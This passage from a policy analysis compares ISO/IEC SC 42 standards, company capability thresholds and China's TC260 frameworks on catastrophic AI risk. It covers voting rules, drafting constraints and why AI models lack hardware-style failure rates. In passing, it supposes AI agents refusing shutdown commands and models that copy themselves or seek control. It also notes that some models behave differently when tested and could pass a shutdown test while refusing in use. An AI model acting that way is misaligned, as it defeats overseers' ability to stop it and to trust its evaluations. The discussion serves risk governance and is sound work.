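They found that companies name in advance the risks to assess, such as help with biological weapons, and set capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, while risk standards contain procedures for finding risks but no set of risks to look for. The standards do require a clear link between criteria and risk, expressed through likelihood and consequences. Company thresholds usually have only an implicit link. They tend to describe a disaster in words, seldom come with a justification, and may not represent the same level of risk across hazards.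 Anthropic explained its choice more openly than most, saying it had loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories.

Aviation offers an example of a justified threshold. The industry accepts a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. No comparable figure exists for frontier AI, and the companies' descriptions of disasters do not provide one.

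Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two approaches. Developers would justify their thresholds, tie them to severity and likelihood, and say in advance what each result can lead to, including a halt to development. Meta already links its thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold a model or release it. Under ISO 31000, an organisation that evaluates a risk can decide to do nothing further. The comparison covers what companies and standards bodies wrote, so it cannot show whether companies keep to their thresholds or whether users of the standards choose sensible criteria.

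### The work programme

ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 61 active projects, 17 of them new since the previous plan. The new projects cover risks in generative AI, reporting of AI incidents, resilience, testing of AI systems (in several parts), and guidance on implementing 42001. Ziosi and colleagues noticed that neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers incident reporting, a gap the new work would fill.

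The plan also placed some of the relevant work years away. The working group on applications expected to identify potential projects on AI agents within 36 months, by about September 2028. The data group had a topic planned sooner, the management of data that agents use as context. A "potential AGI related topic" was five or more years off. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The group responsible for 42001 planned to assess possible revisions of existing work within 36 months, a step that comes before any revision. TC260 published version 2.0 in the same month as this plan, and its appendix on agents a year later.

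These horizons come from an annual planning exercise and do not bind the committee. The 2025 plan assigned the number 42119-8 to a document on testing systems that keep learning, then at least five years away. In April 2026 Singapore announced a proposal under the same number for testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. SC 42 was due to discuss it at its Singapore meeting that month. Shared tests could provide indicators that regulators in different countries would accept, but someone would still have to choose the score at which a developer must stop.

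### Four SC 42 texts against the four-part test

The table uses the same test as for the Chinese frameworks.

| Text | Names the hazard? | Gives an indicator? | Sets a value? | Requires an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not in its risk clauses; "level of automation" is a risk source | No: the organisation chooses | No: the organisation sets its own risk criteria | Partly: assess and treat risks, and have managers accept the rest |
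| ISO/IEC 23894 | Not among its risk sources; same nearest heading | No: the organisation decides how to measure | No: the governing body defines risk appetite | No: recommendations only |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Yes, for a single system: the "out of control state" | Yes: whether the system shows its state and carries out instructions | Partly: "reasonable" limits on a transfer, and a scale of controllability levels | Partly: build in and test ways to take control |
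| ISO/IEC 42005 | Not in its introduction | Partly: impact scales | Left to the organisation, as far as the clause headings show | No: guidance only |

TS 8200 has a better indicator than any version of TC260's framework, because a tester can check whether a system obeys an instruction. TC260's framework handles severity better, because it mentions threats to human survival, while SC 42's definition does not distinguish such threats from an ordinary fault.

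### Open criteria and what a certificate means

The usual defence of open criteria is that ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of every size and type. A dental practice that uses AI to read X-rays and a company that trains frontier models can both apply it, but they need different limits. A limit on self-replication, for example, would be irrelevant to the dental practice. Open criteria also let an organisation add AI to its existing risk process. In *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, Adams reports that early adopters want to treat AI risks like any other risks, although AI risks are more subjective. Other industries have managed with open criteria because they can get specific limits elsewhere. An airline, for example, can use a general risk management method and take the figure of one failure in a billion hours from aviation rules.

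The reply is that a certificate then provides no evidence about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer could earn one without writing a criterion for loss of control. The certificate would still be good evidence that the developer assigns responsibilities, keeps records and reviews its decisions. A customer who wanted to know more would have to see the developer's risk criteria. The developer must make its AI policy and its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", but clause 6.1.1 does not require this for the criteria. The subjectivity Adams remarks on makes this worse, because the more a judgement depends on who makes it, the more an outsider needs to know how they made it.

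The defence is a convincing reason to leave out numerical thresholds, but a much less convincing reason not to mention loss of control at all. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. The requirement sets no limit on emissions, and a dental practice can answer it in one line. A similar requirement for loss of control would be as easy for the dentist to answer, and it would oblige a frontier developer to record an answer that an auditor could ask to see. SC 42 could have included it without agreeing on any threshold.

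The comparison with aviation also depends on a second text that contains the number, and SC 42 has no such text for frontier AI. The closest candidate in its 2025 plan is the new project on risks in generative AI, a category that includes office chatbots and image generators as well as the models that developers worry about losing control of.

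## How each body reaches a decision and what a vote can block

SC 42 could still write the missing text for frontier AI and include a numerical limit. A simple candidate is the shutdown test described earlier, which would bar the release of an AI agent that disobeyed even one of a thousand shutdown commands. Following this hypothetical clause through the procedure can show where such a limit might fail.

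The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, set out the procedure. ISO/IEC (2026) has reissued them in a 21st edition, the first with one set of procedures for both organisations. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that the edition would take effect on 5 October and replace the separate supplement for JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 were therefore approved under earlier editions. ISO's list of the twenty most significant changes includes new deadlines but nothing on the size of majorities, so the required majorities were probably the same in 2023.

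### Starting a project

A company cannot propose a new standard to SC 42 directly. That right belongs to national bodies, the committee's secretariat, other committees, certain partner organisations, the board that manages the technical work, and the chief executive. A developer that wanted the shutdown clause would have to persuade one of these, most likely a national body, to propose it.

The proposer has to justify the project, nominate a leader, supply a first draft or at least an outline, and show that the project fits the committee's business plan or explain why it doesn't. SC 42's 2025 plan put the search for projects on AI agents up to three years away, so the proposer would probably have to explain why the project should start sooner.

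Countries join a committee as participating members, which commit to voting and contributing, or as observing members, which may attend and comment. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, based on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, reports that SC 42 has 45 participating and 25 observing members. Only participating members vote on a proposal, normally over twelve weeks. A proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting support it and at least five of the supporters nominate experts to do the work. If 30 members voted, 11 objectors could block it. Each objector must give a reason, but the secretariat may not judge its merit.

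### How a chair judges consensus

After approval, a working group of experts writes the draft. Participating members nominate most of the experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity, not as national delegates. The group works by consensus. If the experts agree to widen the scope or make significant technical changes, two-thirds of the participating members voting must confirm the change. Adding the shutdown clause to an existing project, such as the one on risks in generative AI, might need that vote as well as the experts' agreement.

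The draft then goes to the whole committee, whose members have eight to sixteen weeks to comment. Drafters must respond to every comment. Members can object to a single clause at this stage, and most of the argument over the shutdown clause would belong here. The chair, who has no vote and cannot represent a country, decides when the members have reached consensus.

If one delegation objects to the clause because no laboratory has validated the test, the chair and the other committee leaders first decide whether this is sustained opposition. For the objection to qualify, the delegation must have voiced its view in minuted meetings and kept to it, the view must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed, and it must come from an important part of the interests concerned. If the objection doesn't qualify, the leaders record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good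 faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". An objector who loses can appeal. If the chair remains in doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the matter.

Some other standards bodies give a lone objector more power. At ASTM International, according to Enright (2019), one negative vote stops a standard from proceeding, even if the person who cast it is not an official voting member. In SC 42, one determined country can delay the shutdown clause but has no formal power to remove it.

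### Eight votes out of thirty

Once the chair finds consensus, the draft goes out for a twelve-week ballot called the enquiry. Every national body in ISO and IEC may vote, including those that take no part in SC 42. The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour
- no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against

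Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted, so a country that dislikes the shutdown clause for political reasons has to find a technical objection to the draft if it wants its negative vote to count.

If 30 participating members and nobody else vote on a draft, and 8 vote against, 73 per cent are in favour, which satisfies the first condition. But 27 per cent are against, so the draft fails the second. With 7 against, the negative share is 23 per cent and the draft passes. When only participating members vote, the one-quarter limit on negative votes is always the stricter condition, because a draft that meets it has at least three-quarters in favour.

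Votes from outside the committee can change the result in either direction. Suppose that all 45 participating members of SC 42 vote, 33 in favour and 12 against. The 12 negative votes are 27 per cent of the total, enough to defeat the draft. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 22 per cent of 55 votes and the draft passes. If the members instead vote 36 to 9 in favour, the draft would pass on their votes alone. But if ten outside votes split evenly, the total against rises to 14 out of 55, just over a quarter, and the draft is defeated.

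Abstentions make it easier to block a draft. Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from the Global South often abstain because they take less part in the work. If 15 of SC 42's 45 participating members abstained and no outside body voted, 30 votes would remain and 8 could defeat a draft, fewer than a fifth of the participating members. OASIS, a consortium that develops open standards, uses the same two fractions for its special majority votes but calculates them from all voting members. An abstention there makes it harder to reach two-thirds in favour, while in ISO it gives every remaining vote, for or against, more weight.

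A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise it usually goes to a final six-week ballot under the same two conditions, and no further technical changes are possible. A country cannot use either ballot to remove only the shutdown clause, or vote in favour on condition that the clause is removed. It has to decide whether the clause is bad enough to justify voting against the whole standard.

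Eight countries that want the clause could also vote against a draft because it had no limit on loss of control, and their votes would count as much as those of eight opponents. The rule protects any sufficiently large minority, so it does not by itself favour standards that omit catastrophic risk. Such standards have an advantage only if the clause's supporters would accept a standard without it more readily than its opponents would accept one with it.

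### The easier route for a technical specification

After a 22 to 8 defeat, the committee can revise the draft and hold another ballot, send it back for comments, cancel the project, or turn the draft into a technical specification. A technical specification needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members voting, with no separate limit on negative votes, so a vote of 22 to 8 or 20 to 10 would be enough.

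ISO and IEC offer the Technical Specification for subjects still under development, such as the measurement of loss of control, and it can contain requirements. SC 42 used this form for TS 8200, which defines an out-of-control state. A majority too small to pass the shutdown clause as an International Standard could therefore still publish it as a Technical Specification.

Supporters would lose some standing, however, because International Standards have a special status under a World Trade Organization agreement. Roberts and Ziosi explain that the agreement encourages countries to base their technical regulations on these standards, with broad exceptions. A number in an International Standard could thus become the starting point for law in many countries, which gives national bodies a reason to fight over a clause that nobody has to follow at first.

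### Dropping a clause before the ballot

Voting thresholds influence drafting well before anyone votes. If 5 of 30 expected voters already oppose a draft for reasons unrelated to loss of control, the draft can survive two more objectors but not three. If the shutdown clause would add three, the experts can save the rest of their work by dropping it, even though only a tenth of the voters object to the clause. Opponents can therefore get a clause removed in a working group much more easily than the thresholds suggest, without ever voting against it.

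Two countries cannot vote the clause out, but they can put pressure on the committee to drop it by delaying the draft. A company with staff on several national committees can do the same if it persuades them all to raise the same objection. If two participating members disagree with the secretariat's plan for moving a committee draft forward, the draft has to go to a meeting. Without agreement there, the committee may take up to twelve weeks to issue another draft, allow at least eight for comments and use up to four to compile them. Another round can therefore last 24 weeks, not counting the wait for the meeting. Under the new rules, ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months, or the final approval stage within 36, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

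These pressures follow from the rules, but whether drafters yield to them is an empirical question. Roberts and Ziosi's interviews offer some evidence, although their case study was fairness in large language models and they don't claim that it represents every subject. Some experts doubted that standards bodies could handle questions of value at all. One said that discussion tends to settle on what a proper procedure would be rather than on the underlying ethical question. Others thought that standards could help if they gave more general technical guidance and avoided ethical positions.

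One example is the numerical limit in the American four-fifths rule, which treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if a protected group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. An interviewee pointed out that deploying a standard that followed this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. A standard can instead set a procedure for checking discrimination and leave the number to each country, which is roughly how ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk criteria. SC 42's 2021 report on bias avoided the conflict by treating bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and not dealing directly with fairness.

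Loss of control may be easier for governments to agree on than fairness, because it is hard to imagine one defending an AI system that nobody can stop. They could still disagree about how much delay and expense a small chance of it justifies, and would then have the same difficulty choosing a number as they do with fairness.

### What theory predicts for a costly clause

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) how large a majority a group should require for its decisions. A larger required majority lowers the risk that other members outvote someone and make them bear the burden of something they don't want. It also makes bargaining take more time and effort, because the last few holdouts can demand more. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected burden and the bargaining effort, so a group should require larger majorities for decisions that could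 hurt a minority badly.

For example, suppose the shutdown clause costs each of 30 countries 1 unit, in testing and delayed releases, and saves each of them 20 units if the danger is real. A country expects to gain if it puts the chance of real danger above 5 per cent. If 22 countries put it at 10 per cent and 8 put it at 2 per cent, each of the 22 expects a net gain of 1 unit and each of the 8 expects a net loss of 0.6. Together the supporters expect to gain 22 units and the opponents to lose 4.8, but the 8 votes against still defeat the draft.

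If the supporters are right about the danger, the block deprives the 30 countries of 30 units of expected benefit, and if the opponents are right, it prevents a loss of 18. The voting rule gives the same result in both cases. A regulator that decided alone would not need a minority's agreement, but the result would depend entirely on its own estimate.

Buchanan and Tullock would expect the two sides to look for a bargain, because the supporters could compensate the opponents and still benefit. In a standards committee, the obvious thing to trade is wording. A requirement could become a recommendation, or "one failure in a thousand" could become "a reasonable limit". Under their model, a costly clause with an uncertain benefit would often stay in the standard in a weaker form. The "reasonable" limits in TS 8200 fit this prediction, but drafters could also have chosen the word because the specification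 has to cover both cars and loan software.

Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012), treat consensus as a war of attrition between sponsors of rival proposals. Each sponsor knows more than the others about the quality of its own proposal, and all of them lose from delay. A sponsor with a better proposal has more reason to wait, so delay tends to weed out weaker proposals.

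This model predicts that the shutdown clause would last only as long as its backers had confidence in it. If its benefit were uncertain, they might give up early, and that could be the right result. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies seldom justify their own capability thresholds, and a committee would be right to reject a poorly justified number. But Farrell and Simcoe assume that all sponsors want a standard in the end, while an opponent of the shutdown clause may be content with no clause at all. Delay then does the opponent little harm, and a deadline for the whole project puts more pressure on the side that wants to add something. A good clause could then lose as easily as a bad one.

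### Formal national standards in China

A formal Chinese standard also has to get through a committee. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), translated into English by SESEC as *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), took effect in March 2023. Under these measures, a standard goes through proposal, project approval, drafting, public comment, technical review, notification abroad, numbering, and final approval and publication. The measures also call for a mandatory standard where a technical requirement protects life, property or national security. A limit on runaway AI would arguably qualify, so the shutdown clause could become a mandatory GB standard.

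Within TC260, a lead organisation drafts the text. According to SESEC's account of the committee's drafting rules, the lead organisation invites participants through TC260's website within 30 days. Participants must belong to TC260's working groups and send technical staff who can stay for the whole process. The national committee carries out the technical review. Such a committee must have at least 25 members, representing producers, operators, users, consumers and the public interest, according to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for prospective members.

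These committees probably approve drafts by a supermajority close to ISO's, but this is unconfirmed. If so, about a quarter of TC260's voters could block the shutdown clause in a formal standard, as a quarter of the votes could in an SC 42 ballot. The contrast between a voting body and a declaring body would then not apply to formal standards.

But similar fractions would not give objectors similar independence. National bodies in SC 42 answer to different countries, and no government can overrule the ballot. In China, the Standardization Administration approves the creation of each committee, evaluates its work regularly and publishes the results, according to SESEC. State authorities also give the final approval to standards. The CAC is present in TC260's ordinary work too. A CAC deputy director, Wang Jingtao, addressed the opening plenary of the committee's first standards week of 2026,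 according to the agenda published by SESEC (2026). A company on TC260 may find it harder to vote against a clause that its regulator wants than a national body in SC 42 would.

### How the frameworks come out

TC260's safety frameworks take a shorter route. The CAC's notice on version 2.0, in Geopolitechs' translation, calls it a technical document of the committee. Under the CAC's guidance, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, brought together specialist AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write it, then released it jointly with TC260. Sheehan and Singer describe both bodies as organisations under the CAC. Xinhua reports that TC260 itself organised the work on version 3.0, again under CAC guidance. Both notices describe guidance, drafting and release, but neither mentions a ballot of members or the formal steps of a national standard. A ballot may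 still have taken place.

TC260 also publishes documents outside the system of national standards, including cybersecurity practice guidelines. It adopted rules for drafting and managing these guidelines in October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*. It can therefore issue a guideline instead of a formal standard, much as SC 42 can issue a specification instead of a standard.

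| Document | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC International Standard | All national bodies that vote, with one vote per country | More than a quarter of all votes against, or fewer than two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour |
| ISO/IEC technical specification | Participating members of the committee | Fewer than two-thirds of their votes in favour |
| Chinese national standard | A national committee reviews it and state authorities approve it | A failed technical review (probably a supermajority vote, unconfirmed) or refusal by the authorities |
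| TC260 safety framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | In practice the CAC; official notices mention no member ballot |

Although there was no ballot, Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as the result of a "consensus-driven process" in which TC260 gathered input from across the AI community to make the text practical and widely accepted in the industry. A CNCERT/CC official presented version 2.0 as a way to deepen consensus on safety, ethics and governance, in line with global trends. The official notice for version 3.0 also gives greater consensus as an aim. These statements come from the organisers and a sympathetic commentator, and they don't show how the drafters handled serious objections.

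TC260's drafters still had a practical reason to seek agreement, because a framework binds nobody and works only if companies choose to follow it or regulators later build on it. If a company such as Alibaba or Huawei told them that the shutdown clause was unworkable, TC260 could publish it anyway, but developers might then ignore it. Objections can therefore lead drafters to drop burdensome clauses even though nobody votes on the text. The CAC can overrule an objector, whereas the chair of SC 42 can only take the draft to a ballot. This difference matters most when the CAC wants a limit enough to accept resistance.

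Geopolitechs also describes the annual frameworks as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while holding back from new binding laws. On that reading, a hard limit would work against their purpose, whatever the companies said.

### China on both sides

China takes part in both systems, which allows a rough test of whether the ballot explains the missing thresholds. In SC 42 it has one vote, so it would need seven allies to defeat a draft in the 30-vote example. To start a project, it would need two-thirds of the votes and at least four other countries willing to send experts. At home, the CAC and TC260 can publish a framework without any foreign votes.

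The Chinese frameworks are apparently not put to a ballot, yet none of the published accounts of their three versions gives a numerical threshold for loss of control. The absence of a ballot is evidently not enough to produce a threshold, so ballots alone do not seem to explain why international texts lack one. The Chinese case does not show whether a ballot would defeat a threshold that somebody did propose, since China may have had its own reasons for not writing one.

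China can also change an international standard for domestic use. Its adoption rules, which SESEC (2025) translated, cover the "equivalent or modified conversion" of ISO and IEC texts into national standards, and the State Administration for Market Regulation encourages adoption in light of national conditions. China appears to have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in this way as the voluntary standard GB/T 45081. An equivalent conversion would keep the open risk criteria, but a modified one could add the shutdown clause, or at least a requirement to consider loss of control, without any other country's consent.

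It is unclear whether SC 42 has ever removed a clause on catastrophic risk that a national body or an expert had proposed. Roberts and Ziosi note that very little about how standards are made is public, often not even who proposed or helped draft them. The committee's own files would be more useful, because its secretariat has to compile the comments on each committee draft and, after an enquiry, send national bodies every comment with its own observations. If a country had asked for a shutdown limit in a written comment, the files should contain both the request and the answer. But if an expert had decided not to propose a clause because they expected it to add three votes against the draft, there would be no record of it.

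## Reasons other than voting why ISO texts lack catastrophic thresholds

A standard can lack a clause on loss of control even if nobody opposed one. SC 42 drafted ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 early in the history of frontier AI, for organisations of every type, under drafting rules that exclude some kinds of statement, and with a particular mix of participants. Any of these conditions could explain the omission.

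Neither standard sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of refused shutdown commands, or mentions the hazard. The two omissions may have different causes.

### The age of the texts

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi, so SC 42 would have started work on 23894 between February 2020 and August 2021, and on 42001 between December 2020 and June 2022. Both periods ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic published its first safety policy with capability levels in September 2023, three months before 42001 came out, when the draft was probably at or near its final ballot and closed to technical changes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes both standards as addressing mainly narrow AI, which handles a limited kind of task.

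This makes the comparison with TC260's framework uneven, since version 2.0 appeared 21 months after 42001. Version 1.0 is a closer match because it appeared only nine months after 42001, and it already described AI that copies itself and seeks control. SC 42 had also encountered the idea of an uncontrollable system by then, since it began TS 8200 in August 2021, probably while other experts were drafting the management standards.

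The age of the ISO texts also becomes a weaker explanation for the missing thresholds each year. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, but a committee can start a revision whenever it chooses, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. At the usual pace, a new edition of ISO/IEC 23894 would be due around 2028. By contrast, TC260 has published three versions of its framework in two years.

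Part of that difference in speed comes from consensus. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the committees down, because newcomers joined midway and reopened nearly settled points. A consensus process can therefore produce a dated text even if every member would have welcomed a clause on loss of control. Timing is an alternative to the explanation that ballots filter out thresholds, but it depends partly on how SC 42 makes decisions.

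### Limits that a management standard may not contain

Annex SL of the 2021 edition of the ISO/IEC directives contains special rules for management system standards, including a common structure that ISO/IEC 42001 follows. Before members vote on starting such a standard, the proposer must write a justification study, and the board that manages ISO's technical work must approve the study.

Under one criterion for the study, a management system standard may not include test methods, product specifications or "performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)" for the products or services of the organisation that applies it. The shutdown clause contains both a test method (the thousand commands) and a limit (no refusals). ISO could have kept it out of 42001 on both grounds, whatever the national bodies thought about runaway AI.

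This is the most direct explanation for why 42001 has no numerical threshold, and it needs no assumptions about anyone's motives. It does not explain why the standard leaves out loss of control, because Annex SL allows a committee to add subject-specific text, including new subclauses, bullet points and explanatory notes, as long as the additions don't contradict the common text. SC 42 used this freedom to add the AI impact assessment, and it could have added a requirement to consider loss of control in the same way.

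The exclusion also does not explain why SC 42 has no separate product standard with a limit for frontier AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* explains that ISO and IEC do not set their own agenda. They respond to market need, which members demonstrate by proposing and approving projects. Such a standard may therefore be missing only because no member asked for it.

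### Requirements that an auditor can check

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which covers drafting, allows a requirement only if somebody can verify objectively whether a product or organisation meets it. This excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong", as well as requirements on a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test could check them in a reasonably short time.

The ISO/IEC directives allow only requirements that can be verified, so SC 42 could not require a developer to "prevent loss of control". An auditor's finding that every system is under control on one day is little evidence about the following year. TC260 can recommend circuit breakers for undefined "extreme situations" because its framework is guidance. SC 42 put the "reasonable" limits of TS 8200 in the introduction, where the directives do not allow requirements.

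The shutdown clause would satisfy the verifiability rule, since an auditor can count how many of a thousand commands a system obeys. The rule excludes broad promises about loss of control but allows narrow tests related to it. It does not apply to 23894, which consists of recommendations, so SC 42 could have listed loss of control among the risk sources there without any test.

A verifiable test can still mislead. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI. They sort the open problems in managing its risks into three groups: unsettled science, conflicts between new practices and established risk management, and agreed practices that are carried out badly. How to interpret a shutdown test belongs in the first group. A model that recognises the test might obey all thousand commands and then refuse one in use, so a committee could reasonably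 decline to certify systems on the basis of the test.

### Who takes part

Companies that would have to meet a limit may also have kept it out. The best-known figures on corporate participation in AI standards concern a European committee. JTC 21, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up, writes the standards that companies can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Because CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of participants, the campaign group behind Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) searched online for people who claimed to be involved. It found 143:

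| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55 per cent of the members the search found. But ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts, so the search found fewer than half of them. The corporate share of the whole committee could be anywhere from 26 per cent, if none of the other 157 or so worked for a company or consultancy, to 78 per cent, if all of them did. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't.

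The claim that industry supplies most participants is better supported than the exact percentage, because the European Commission (2025) conceded in written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory that this is still the case. The Commission called it a functional feature of highly technical standards. It also named consumer, trade union and equality organisations that take part, and said that several EU officials follow the discussions.

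Even an exact count of participants would not show what they wanted. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, gave more direct evidence when he told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards on best practice to enforceable requirements. An anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting, and later realising that all seven had the same line manager. This suggests one way a company could create the appearance of consensus. Both accounts concern European work on matters such as bias and risk management, though, and neither mentions a threshold for loss of control.

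Roberts and Ziosi heard similar accounts about ISO and IEC. Several interviewees said that some large technology companies place experts on the committees of several countries and so influence more than one national vote. But they also said that some developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Such companies have little tradition of standards work and prefer quicker forums. If the people who know most about capability thresholds were not in SC 42, its standards may lack one because nobody proposed it. Either corporate dominance or corporate absence could therefore explain the omission.

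Companies help draft Chinese standards too. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the main drafters of a 2026 standard included 18 vehicle manufacturers, among them BYD and Xiaomi. Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen also took part, as did technology suppliers linked to Huawei and Baidu. The standard began as a recommended one in 2024 and became mandatory under the industry ministry, so it now binds the companies that helped write it. Heavy corporate involvement in drafting is therefore compatible with a binding safety standard, at least when a ministry makes the final decision.

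### Fifty interviews on value judgements

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, chosen for their different stakes in the formal standards bodies. Some wrote standards in organisations such as ISO, some worked in competing bodies such as industry consortia, and some used standards in government or business. People who write standards know the procedures best but have an interest in their own institution producing more of them. One interviewee remarked that to some standards writers everything looks like a nail for ISO to hammer. The sample is large for this kind of research because the group was so varied that it took more interviews before new ones stopped adding much.

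The interviewees identified four obstacles to standards for advanced AI: few organisations adopt them, some groups can't afford to take part, the technology changes too fast, and some questions depend on values. The last bears most directly on thresholds, because members of a standards committee have to express disagreements in technical terms. Suppose one country would accept an AI agent that ignores one in 1,000 shutdown commands, and another would accept no more than one in 10,000. They may agree completely about how the agent behaves but differ over how much risk its benefits are worth. More testing can't settle that disagreement, and the committee has no good way to discuss it.

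One of the three options Roberts and Ziosi considered was for newer organisations to replace the formal standards bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. But companies needed common internet protocols for their products to work together, whereas a safety standard mostly protects other people, so companies have less reason to write a strict one unprompted. Another option was for the formal bodies to use their faster procedures, such as one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think these procedures are still too slow for AI and make it easier for companies to capture the process.

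One proposal is for ISO and IEC to standardise settled, "trailing-edge" matters, such as management practices, and to work with partners, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia, that would write detailed specifications for the "leading edge". Under this arrangement, the partners would write any capability threshold for frontier models.

If SC 42's members share this view, they may have left thresholds out deliberately, without a dispute. The study cannot establish that, because it examined fairness in large language models and its advice concerns what the bodies should do. The advice also would not justify leaving loss of control unmentioned, because Roberts and Ziosi want ISO to work on management practice, which would include a requirement to consider the hazard.

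### Consensus standards with numerical limits

International standards can include numbers even when choosing them involves value judgements. IEC 61508, first published between 1998 and 2000, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system acting correctly when needed. For example, a device might close a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels, each with a numerical range.

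Level 3 is the second strictest. It requires a safety function that works continuously to have a dangerous failure rate below one per 10 million hours, or about one in 1,140 years. Level 4 begins below one per 100 million hours. For a function needed no more than once a year, level 3 requires the chance of failure when needed to be between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. If the pressure in the reactor rises too far once a year, a level 3 device will fail to stop it about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years.

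The IEC 61508 scale meets most of the four-part test. The indicator is the dangerous failure rate, the value is the range, and a designer whose device misses the range has to improve it or claim a lower level. The designer identifies the hazard through analysis, and either the designer or an industry-specific standard sets the level that hazard requires. The committee could therefore agree on a scale without agreeing on how much risk every country should tolerate.

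ISO 26262, the version for road vehicles, assigns a level from A to D according to how badly a fault could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. A steering fault that no driver could correct at motorway speed would reach level D, for which the target is less than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours. The standard thus grades a driver's loss of control over a car and sets a numerical target for it. National bodies approved it through the ISO ballot, so the need for broad agreement does not in itself rule out numerical limits on lethal failures.

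However, these calculations cover random hardware failures, such as a worn valve or a broken sensor. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 treat mistakes in software design mainly by prescribing work procedures, with stricter reviews and tests at higher safety levels. The committees used numbers only where engineers could estimate a failure rate. An AI model that resists shutdown is more like a software fault than a worn valve. Both standards are therefore good evidence against the idea that consensus voting generally prevents numerical thresholds, and they support the explanation that measurement is the obstacle.

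### Why a model has no failure rate

For hardware, engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of the parts. Suppose the reactor's safety device has a sensor with 40 dangerous failures per billion hours, a control unit with 10 and a valve with 30. If the failure of any one part can disable the device, the total is 80 per billion hours, which is within the level 3 range of 10 to 100. With a valve rated at 60, the total would be 110 and the device would drop to level 2. The rates come from stress tests and records of thousands of parts in use. The method works because parts of one type wear out in similar ways and mostly fail independently.

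Testers can also count a model's refusals. If an AI agent obeys 1,000 shutdown commands in a row, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would refuse fewer than about 3 in 1,000 under the same conditions. Showing a rate below one in 1,000, the upper end of level 3 for rarely used functions, takes about 3,000 commands without a refusal. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, which is still a modest number for software tests.

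The phrase "under the same conditions" is the weak point. Whether an agent refuses a command depends on what it is doing, so a thousand commands given while it summarises emails are little evidence of how it will respond when it has administrator access to a company's servers. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so a situation that makes one copy refuse may make every copy refuse at once. An update can suddenly change the model's behaviour. Some models, unlike valves, also behave differently when they are being inspected.

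Permanent loss of control has no past cases from which to estimate its probability. Reactor meltdowns are also too rare for engineers to estimate their probability from past cases alone, so they combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies along each path to an accident. Nobody has agreed on the corresponding steps for AI or how likely each one is.

### Driving as an intermediate case

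Automated driving lies between the two, since software makes the decisions but people can count the accidents. In September 2026 China announced that it would lead its first international standard on AI safety in cars, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CRI. Chinese and American experts lead the project jointly, with others from Germany, France and Japan taking part. Existing international standards on the subject contain only general safety principles, which the project aims to turn into quantitative indicators and practical safeguards.

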